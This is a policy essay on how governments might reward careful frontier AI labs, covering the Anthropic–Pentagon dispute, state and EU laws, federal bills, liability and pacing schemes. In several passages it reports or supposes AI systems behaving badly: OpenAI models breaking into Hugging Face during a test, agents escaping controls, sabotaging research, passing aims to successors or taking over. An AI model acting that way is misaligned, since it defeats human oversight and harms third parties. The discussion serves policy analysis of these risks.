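The forecast also shows that the pressure on Anthropic came mainly from the threatened loss of other customers, whom the government was trying to frighten away. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the most that Anthropic could have earned from its two-year Pentagon agreement.

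Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported safety provisions as "safety theater". By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move away from Anthropic was nearly complete for classified work. How much money Anthropic's rivals gained is unclear.

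Anthropic kept some government business because officials wanted its Mythos model, which gave it more leverage than a lab with a less useful model would have had. It announced Mythos in April, offering it for cyber defence, and briefed several agencies on it. Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA and NASA began deploying the model that month, while the government was telling courts that Anthropic couldn't be trusted.

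It is harder to show that the dispute changed any lab's limits on use. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions before the ultimatum, and it kept the last two. Lin's order doesn't record any rival loosening its terms in response. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so they may have had few restrictions to drop.

Tillipman argues that every other frontier developer saw the consequences of defying the government. This is plausible, and trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. But a lab that accepts "any lawful use" may have no objection to the uses Anthropic refused. Some employees of OpenAI and Google did oppose the punishment, and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

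Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, but talk of a supply chain risk began only after the argument became public. The government maintains that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Other labs that believe Lin's account of the motive might keep their limits but stop discussing them, and outsiders would then hear less about what the models can't safely do.

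### The June memorandum

On 5 June, while both cases were under way, Trump signed a memorandum that made much of the Pentagon's position general policy for defence and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change one without the government's approval. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, summarised by Fudan University, links this provision directly to the Anthropic dispute.

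As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), agencies will probably turn the policies into contract requirements.

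The memorandum doesn't mention limits on use, so its effect on a company like Anthropic is uncertain. A written limit alone doesn't let the supplier switch anything off. A model trained to refuse certain orders is a harder case, since an agency could decide that the supplier had blocked the model's use. The memorandum doesn't say how many incidents make a pattern or whether the company can respond before losing its contracts, and it creates no rights that a company can enforce in court.

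An administration could also use the same power to promote safety. The memorandum's policies call for reliable, controllable AI systems and rule out unlawful surveillance. An agency could therefore drop a lab whose models kept escaping their controls.

### Whether a power to reward caution can punish it

One objection to differential incentives is that officials given discretion to reward careful labs may use it against those labs. The Anthropic case supports this objection imperfectly, because the two supply chain laws were meant to counter threats to government systems, not to reward careful labs. But the case does show that an administration can apply a broad security power to an American company that declined two uses of its product partly on safety grounds.

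The two sides also disagreed about what caution required. Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable to control weapons, while the Pentagon thought it dangerous to depend on a supplier that might withhold something in a war. Officials asked to reward "responsible" developers could have sincerely decided that Anthropic wasn't one.

Officials could pressure labs even without safety incentives, because any buyer can drop a supplier. Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can still stop using Claude because it dislikes the terms. But new incentives would give officials more to withhold. If Anthropic had also relied on the government for cheap compute, fast permits and a tax credit, it would have had more to lose by refusing the Pentagon. This is a good reason to attach narrow conditions to such benefits and to have them administered by officials who aren't negotiating with the same labs.

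Political loyalty is an even worse basis for these decisions than a disputed idea of safety. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no. If it can, an administration with different politics could end contracts with labs that had supported Trump.

### Legal limits and safeguards

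On Lin's reading of the law, the government can choose its suppliers but can't punish one for its opinions. Before blacklisting an American company, it must share the unclassified evidence and let the company answer in writing, unless there is a real emergency. The 2010 law also requires the defense secretary to tell Congress which milder measures the department considered and why they wouldn't work, but Hegseth's letters to Congress didn't discuss any. The department's rules call for its intelligence under secretary to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote the one on Anthropic while he was negotiating the contract.

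The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows the government much more, upholding an immediate exclusion on urgent national security grounds. Anthropic argues that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Until the full court acts, labs can't be sure which protections they have against the Pentagon.

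Court review is also slow. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide the case even after expediting it, longer than the 180 days the Pentagon had given its staff to remove Claude. A later victory could restore Anthropic's right to compete, but it wouldn't bring back work that had already gone to OpenAI or Google.

Notice before a penalty would therefore help a lab more than a lawsuit afterwards. Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about remote access in a short letter. A law creating safety benefits could require this notice, a written explanation and an assessor who took no part in the contract talks. It could also adopt Tillipman's proposal for published methods and accredited outside assessors, so that labs would know in advance what standard they had to meet.

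These safeguards work only if officials follow them before they decide. Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties on a Friday, and Michael's memo justifying them was ready the next Monday.

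## Laws whose burden depends on size, conduct or proof

A legislature can write the conditions for favourable treatment into law, which leaves less to the judgement of a contracting officer or a defence secretary. It usually does this with a conditional rule, a legal duty or exemption that depends on a developer's size, conduct or evidence of safety. A law might exempt small developers, or treat labs more leniently if they follow an approved practice. It might forbid a release until the lab has shown that its model is safe enough, or let labs proceed but make them pay for any harm.

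### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law written for frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, after Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The version they had passed in June would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Amendments adopted in March 2026 dropped the ban and cut the fines. The European Union's AI Act includes rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task.

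| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Size line | Over 10²⁶ training operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500m | Same as California | Over 10²⁵ training operations |
| Main duties above the line | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model | Much the same, plus registration with a state office | Test the model, reduce its "systemic" risks and keep it secure |
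| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |

An operation is a single calculation, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is emerging that labs should write and publish safety frameworks, as most of the largest labs already did.

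The fines differ far more than the duties. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which OpenAI took in about every 40 minutes in 2025, when its revenue was about $13 billion. A fine of 3% of that revenue would be about $390 million. A $1 million fine is far too small to make a lab delay a release, though the publicity might.

SB 53 also lets each lab write the standard it has to meet. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. A lab's lawyers could reasonably conclude from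 this dispute that its next framework should promise less.

### Life near a size threshold

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token of text. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would therefore take 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold in California's SB 53. Another 2 trillion tokens would take it over. A lab training such a model has a reason to stop early, even though the model would be slightly worse. It can't avoid the threshold by calling further training "fine-tuning", because SB 53 counts that too.

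The $500 million revenue threshold probably distorts behaviour less. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year and a lab keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales. The lab would then need $525 million in revenue to recover the cost of crossing the threshold, so a lab at $499 million might put off signing a contract. But a lab whose revenue doubles every year would grow from $500 million to $525 million in less than a month.

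A bigger problem is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train an extremely capable model and still avoid most of SB 53's requirements because it has no revenue.

A fixed compute threshold can also come to both miss dangerous models and catch ordinary ones. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, a lab could match today's 10²⁶ model in two years with an eighth of the compute, and the law wouldn't cover it. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more companies reach the threshold. At $2 an hour for one of Nvidia's H100 chips, 10²⁶ operations cost very roughly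 $140 million, and the price will fall.

These thresholds therefore need regular updating. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament, and can also designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Carnegie's case for regulating the company

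In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose basing a law's duties on the developer rather than on any one model. The trigger might be how much a company spends each year on AI research and development.

One argument for regulating the company rather than the model is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Labs now get large improvements from letting a model reason for longer before it answers, and the training total doesn't include that compute. Another argument is that danger can arise before a lab has released anything. The lab can use a model internally for months to speed up its own research, or lose its research secrets to a spy. A rule that applies to a finished model comes too late for this, whereas a rule for the company can cover its security, its internal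 use of models and its treatment of employees who raise concerns. Bank supervisors similarly examine the whole bank as well as its individual loans.

A spending test would cover a rich start-up with no sales but not a university that trained one large model. A lab near the threshold would have a reason to under-report its research spending, for example by booking engineers as product staff. Chinese firms did the reverse, relabelling other spending as research to get a tax cut. A lab that claimed a research tax credit would also have a reason to report more, which might keep it fairly honest.

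The weak point of the Carnegie approach is that it could miss an efficient developer. DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost under $6 million. The run used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the European threshold. V3 was not dangerous, but a later model trained as cheaply might be, and no test of inputs would identify it. The Carnegie approach is still better than a compute threshold alone, particularly if regulators can extend the rules to a developer whose models prove unexpectedly capable.

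### What signing the European code earns

The EU also distinguishes between developers by conduct. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can meet the Act's duties on transparency, copyright and safety. Signing is voluntary, but providers must meet those duties whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty.

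A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission mainly checks whether it is keeping to the code. A company that does not sign has to explain how its own methods satisfy the Act and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signatories can still be found in breach, because the Act reserves a formal presumption of compliance for official European standards, which take longer to write.

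Signing the code saves legal work and requires few changes from a lab that already nearly meets its requirements. A lab far from meeting them probably gains too little from signing to justify changing how it trains models, and may do better to hire lawyers and argue. The code also gives signatories little reason to exceed its requirements. But it can be updated faster than the Act, so the Commission can raise the requirements without reopening the legislation.

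### Permission that depends on evidence

A stricter law requires a lab to provide proof before it acts, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is below a stated level. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an early American example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in 2025. The bill would require the Energy Department to test any system above a compute threshold before its release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

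The burden of proof matters a great deal when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that, after testing a model, officials think there is a 30% chance it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The lab can't release the model if it has to prove that the model is safe, but the government probably can't stop the release if it has to prove that the model is dangerous.

The burden of proof also determines who suffers when officials are slow. If labs need approval before release, an understaffed agency delays all of them, so they will lobby for more staff or laxer tests. Labs benefit from a weak agency if they can release models unless the government objects. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of one regulatory blueprint, warns that a testing requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the federal testing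 office, is still small. The institute adds that with only about five frontier labs, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

A lab just short of the standard can improve the model or the evidence. It can also, less honestly, search less hard for dangerous abilities. If the law requires permission only for release, the lab can still use the model internally, and that may be the use that speeds up the race most.

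### The proposals in Congress

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, but its proposals have become much stronger since the summer. The current debate began in June 2026 with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that they turned its core into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks later. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

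*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have frontier models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic's draft, which it circulated in Congress before Politico published it in October, would give the government much less power.

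| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what proof | Who tests | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Federal government | A finding that it is dangerous; no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Federal government, by withholding approval | Lab must win approval before release | Independent verification organisations | Stronger state laws survive |
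| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary | Model must meet government standards; Secretary can stop one that seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the labs | Stronger state laws survive |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators who need no licence | Overrides some state laws |

Critics of Anthropic's draft focused on its definition of a catastrophe. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, gives the threshold as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the same figures, as did the July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft matters more than these figures. The July text required only a "foreseeable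 and material risk" of such harm. A model that was hiding its aims, or that terrorists had not yet thought of using, might be extremely dangerous even if no one could show a judge that a particular disaster was close.

A court hearing before the government acts has advantages, and Anthropic has good reason to want one after its dispute with the Pentagon. A legislature could provide most of the same protection by letting officials halt a model for a few weeks and requiring them to defend the order in court before extending it.

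The SAFE AI Act would regulate the labs' internal work the most, because evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to release. The difference matters because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no customer was using them. The SAFE draft would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

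The bill would take a long time to have much effect, though. Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once but that most other measures would start after 18 months, which is as long as the takeoff period in Gan's model. The delay would give labs a reason to finish their riskiest work before the duties began. The bill's sponsors could reduce this problem by requiring incident reports and government access to models first, since neither needs a finished set of safety standards.

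It is also uncertain whether the three bills will pass. Celeste Maloy is the only Republican supporting any of them. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, a month before the present Congress ends, and bills that haven't passed by then must be reintroduced in the next one.

### What happens to state law

The federal proposals have changed most on pre-emption, the power of federal law to displace state law. The June draft would have blocked state laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper wrote in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this could displace three state laws on frontier developers. The July bill was narrower and would have taken precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER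 Act Is Congress's Best*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were still discussing a text in September that would impose a duty of care, allow models to be blocked and override state laws. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state rules.

Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for a single national law, saying that experience with other digital technologies shows a patchwork of rules to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The argument is stronger for small-business chatbots than for frontier models, because California and New York now have nearly the same thresholds and duties, and a lab with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to meet two reporting deadlines. It would be more persuasive for frontier models if ten states each required a different safety test.

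Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. In September, a coalition that included ARI asked Senate leaders for a federal minimum that states could exceed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) likewise describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

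A federal floor is useful while nobody knows which rules work, because a state can try one and others can copy it or avoid it. It also limits the damage if a future administration stops enforcing the federal law. Anthropic's position isn't settled. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the company called its wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

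### Whether the rules favour large labs

The revenue threshold in California and New York mostly removes the burden of compliance costs on small firms, because it exempts those that would suffer most. The smallest labs above the threshold are still at a disadvantage, since the $5 million in the earlier example would be 1% of their revenue.

Approval systems are harder to defend on this point. A three-month wait might merely annoy Google, which has income from search advertising, but might bankrupt a lab with one model and impatient investors. NetChoice, a technology trade group, also told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the June draft's audits and data sharing could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets. Fixed deadlines for the regulator would help limit delays, and penalties for evaluators who leak would help protect trade secrets.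 Exempting small labs from testing would be unwise if their models were as dangerous as Google's.

### Liability for the harm itself

Liability makes labs pay for the harm they cause and leaves them to work out how to avoid paying, so officials don't have to decide in advance what counts as safe.

How strongly liability deters a risky release depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, a victim has to show that the lab failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the lab pays for the damage however careful it was. Suppose a lab has taken every reasonable precaution and a release would still carry a 1% risk of $10 billion in damage, an expected harm of $100 million. The lab expects to make $60 million from the release. Under negligence it would owe nothing if things went wrong, so it releases the model. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $40 million, so it waits.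 The legal economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence can make people careful in what they do but doesn't stop them doing too much of it. In an AI race, that includes moving too fast.

California is trying to use existing law. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). This argument is close to negligence, so the case may depend largely on what OpenAI knew about its models beforehand and how other labs were containing theirs.

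The suit could make labs more careful even before a judgment, because a state can demand internal documents and executives don't want to read an ignored warning aloud in court. But a lab that expects its records to become evidence may also write down fewer warnings.

Two proposals would make such cases easier to bring. Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, which sounds closer to strict liability. A victim like Hugging Face would then have less need to prove that the lab had been careless.

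### Damages too large to pay

The main objection to relying on liability is that a lab can't pay the full damages from a catastrophe. Suppose a lab with assets of $200 billion runs a 0.1% yearly risk of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the lab can't pay more than its assets, so its expected liability is only $200 million a year. This gives it a tenth of the incentive it should have to reduce the risk. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody could sue and the lab would pay nothing.

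The law professor Gabriel Weil suggests a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages when a lab causes a smaller accident of a kind that could have been a catastrophe. In the example, $1.8 billion of expected harm a year is uncollectable. If the lab had a 5% chance each year of a smaller accident with the same cause, punitive damages of $36 billion for each such accident would, on average, equal that uncollectable amount.

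This is clever, and it would make labs take near misses very seriously. But if the smaller accident did $100 million in damage, the punitive award would be 360 times as large, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the actual damages will rarely be constitutional. The method also does nothing about a catastrophe that no smaller accident precedes. And because a huge penalty would give labs more reason to hide near misses, the method would need compulsory reporting and whistleblower protection.

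### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

A law can also require the money to be available beforehand. The United States has done this for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. A plant's owner has to buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident does more damage than that, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, the total comes to about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress has promised to consider what to do about any damage beyond it.

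The scheme has two features that could suit AI. Insurers inspect the plants they cover and, unlike an auditor hired by a lab, have their own money at risk. One operator's accident also costs all the others money, so each has a reason to care how its competitors behave. If five frontier labs each had to promise $20 billion on the same terms, victims of an accident could draw on $100 billion.

However, an equal pool weakens each lab's incentive to prevent accidents, because the lab that causes one would pay only a fifth of the cost. To fix this, contributions would have to rise with each lab's risk, which would again require measuring that risk. The pool would also cover only 5% of the $2 trillion catastrophe. Congress passed Price-Anderson largely to encourage companies to build reactors, and a similar liability cap for AI would subsidize the riskiest labs most.

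Insurers also know much less about AI risks than about nuclear ones. The worst accident at an American nuclear plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and engineers have had decades to study it. In 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Compulsory AI insurance might therefore be very expensive or impossible to buy, and a law requiring it would then act as a ban. A modest requirement, covering accidents up to a few billion dollars, seems more practical. It would bring in outside inspectors with a financial reason to be strict, though it wouldn't solve the problem of catastrophic accidents.

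### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a developer from some liability if it follows a stated practice. Under an Ohio safe harbour dating from 2018, a company whose cybersecurity programme meets recognised standards has a defence in court if hackers steal its customers' data. Safe harbours appeal to governments because they reward good practice without public spending, and labs value predictable rules.

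A lab may do only what the safe harbour requires. Suppose following the practice costs a lab $50 million and protects it from $200 million in expected damages. The lab will comply. But it won't spend another $10 million on a precaution that would prevent $30 million of harm, as it would without the safe harbour, because it no longer has to pay for that harm. So the protection increases precautions at labs that would otherwise do very little, but reduces them at labs that would have done more than it requires.

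Protection from liability is worse if the practice that earns it is mostly paperwork. In April 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, under which frontier developers would not have been liable for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion in damage, unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish safety and transparency reports. The bill does not appear to have become law. A few employees could have done the work needed to meet that condition, and the protection would have applied to the accidents where care matters most.

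The Institute for Security and Technology reaches a similar view, arguing that liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", would give a lab's other obligations consequences. A narrower safe harbor could still be useful. A legislature could let compliance count as evidence of reasonable care, and a victim could rebut it by showing that the lab knew of a danger and ignored it. The legislature could also limit the protection to smaller harms, and withdraw it from any lab that had hidden an incident or kept evaluators away from its strongest model.

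## Limits on speed that loosen when risk falls

A government can also limit how fast a lab's models improve, as the SAFE AI draft would let officials do. Such pacing is milder than a pause, which stops certain work until somebody allows it to resume. The lab keeps developing AI, but its permitted speed depends on evidence about the danger, so a lab that can show its work is safe may go faster.

*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed an earlier scheme in which a developer stops some of its research if its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers do the same once they hear about it. A failed test would be extremely expensive, so evaluators would come under pressure to pass doubtful models. Slowing a lab by a fifth would cost it much less, and a regulator could justify that on weaker evidence.

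### The employees' letter and the replies

Pacing became a popular idea in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies. More than 1,300 people signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to use it yet.

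That month's break-in at Hugging Face made the idea more urgent. OpenAI paused its model training afterwards, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development while society prepared.

Dario Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little point in the pause campaigners proposed in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then.

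Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Second, labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

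The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that proposed special compute zones, had replied to the employees in August. It found some evidence that labs were getting close to automating AI research, but was much less sure how much this would accelerate progress, how dangerous it would be, or whether pacing was the right response. IFP used an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. That estimate is already out of date, as the evaluator METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November.

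IFP nevertheless concluded that the government should prepare, because the possible harms are serious and a frightened public might otherwise demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centres. IFP would define pacing as an if-then rule. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, and if a lab began such research, they would give it incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers or to safety work. Even with pacing, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

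Most of IFP's 23 recommendations would be useful even without a slowdown, such as giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, over eight times its present budget. IFP also wants policies that don't put careful companies at a disadvantage and don't create an agency that a later government is likely to misuse. A speed limit that labs can evade would fail the first test, and one that depends on officials' opinions might fail the second.

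### Three limits that auditors can check

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed set of options, *How to pace the US frontier*, in August 2026. It describes four regimes, each harder to run than the last but more effective if the government runs it well.

The first is a temporary pause while officials prepare something better. The government could require labs to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. Labs would still earn money but couldn't train new frontier models. A little progress would continue, because labs could still stockpile training data and find ways to run models more efficiently.

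The second regime divides up a lab's compute. At least 70% might have to go to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would otherwise struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the AI Futures Project would make labs publish the code and results from the safety share. A lab that used this compute to make its models smarter would be funding work that its rivals could use. But a lab won't want to use its best secret methods in work that it has to publish, so the safety research may be less relevant. The group would therefore start with a 5% safety share and raise it once the publication rules worked.

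The government would test the labs' internal models and adjust the shares if capabilities rose too quickly. It would also have to stop labs from getting round the rule through their customers. A lab could sell computing time to another company, then buy the training data that company produced with it. The AI Futures Project proposes banning labs from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data.

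Under the third regime, labs could use AI in their research only if the model had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. This would delay the day when a model is capable enough to sabotage research or pass its own aims to its successor. The public would also probably get new models before labs used them for research. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might accept this rule, because if they are right, a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one and the rule would hold labs back only a little. Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research, which could be awkward at a company where AI writes most of the code.

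The group recommends either the second regime or the third. Both would gain a lot of time while models are still fairly weak, but extra time is worth more later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety research. The nine-month rule is better in this respect because it slows progress more at high levels of capability.

### A cap on each company's risk

The fourth regime limits risk directly. Several outside assessors would get employee-level access to each lab and estimate the chance that its work over some coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every lab, and set a cap that no lab's average may exceed. Assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody can learn from a catastrophe that ends human control.

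A lab would use a safety case to argue for a low estimate of risk. The safety case might set out what the lab would do if a training run produced a more capable model than expected, or if a model tried to get unmonitored access to a data centre. The assessors would also want to know who has the power to withdraw a misbehaving model, and whether that person would use it.

The AI Futures Project illustrates the cap with the example that Gan borrowed to compare a race with a common rule. In it, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The cap lowers that chance to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that averages roughly 1% risk per company per month.

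All these numbers are judgments, and the group offers them only as an example. It says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will improve and how hard it will be to align. The fall from 75% to 40% is therefore not evidence that a cap would work, though it does show how much danger people who favour pacing think might remain. American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash.

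Whether 1% is the right cap also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together run a 42% risk over 18 months. But a cap would slow them down, and if that stretched the period to 30 months, the total would be about 60%. Five companies would reach about 60% in 18 months. The government would have to tighten the monthly cap if progress took longer or more companies joined, or give each company a total allowance of risk.

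### Why a safer method could win

A cap on risk is a differential incentive because it lets the safest lab go fastest. A hypothetical example shows how this could change a lab's choice of methods. Suppose that for each method, risk is proportional to speed. A lab's usual training method advances it one step a month at a 4% monthly risk. Another method, which produces models whose reasoning people can read, advances it half a step a month at a 0.5% monthly risk.

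Without a cap, the lab would probably choose the usual method or fall behind a rival that did. With a 1% cap, it could use the usual method at only a quarter of full speed, so the safer method would be twice as fast. A limit on research compute wouldn't have this effect, because the usual method would still be twice as fast on the remaining chips.

The AI Futures Project suggests that labs might even adopt methods that are ten times less efficient, which seems optimistic for most of the period. If such a method were also ten times slower, it would be the faster choice under a 1% cap only when the usual method carried a risk of more than 10% a month. In the group's own example, the average risk at full speed is about 2.5% per company. But the risk probably rises as models improve, so a lab might accept that loss of efficiency near the end of the period.

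The cap would also reward precautions unrelated to training, such as paying for more monitoring of the lab's own AI agents. If a lab caught a model trying to pass on its aims to the next model, the lab would have a reason to withdraw it and fix the problem. Under a compute limit, the lab could keep using the model as long as it stayed within its share of compute.

### Who estimates the risk

The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk cap would be the best regime, but also the one most exposed to government malice and incompetence. With a compute limit, every frontier company faces the same percentages, and an investigator can check how each one used its chips. A company might bribe officials to ignore a breach, but the records could expose them. With a risk cap, nobody can prove that an estimate of 1.2% should have been 0.8%, even though the difference could determine whether a lab may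 train its next model.

An administration that disliked a lab, as Trump's disliked Anthropic, could appoint assessors who shared its opinion. An administration friendly to a lab could appoint people who never found a serious risk. Giving each assessor the same weight for every lab wouldn't help much if the assessors were biased.

Honest officials might also fail, because they would need several competent assessors who could put a number on an unprecedented danger. METR's existing report on risks at frontier labs gives no such numbers, and the labs would press assessors for low estimates. A monthly cap also does little for safety research that pays off only years later, and it may leave out the danger that somebody steals a model and uses it carelessly. A government would be wise to keep a compute limit as a backstop, because officials would find it harder to adjust to help or hurt one lab.

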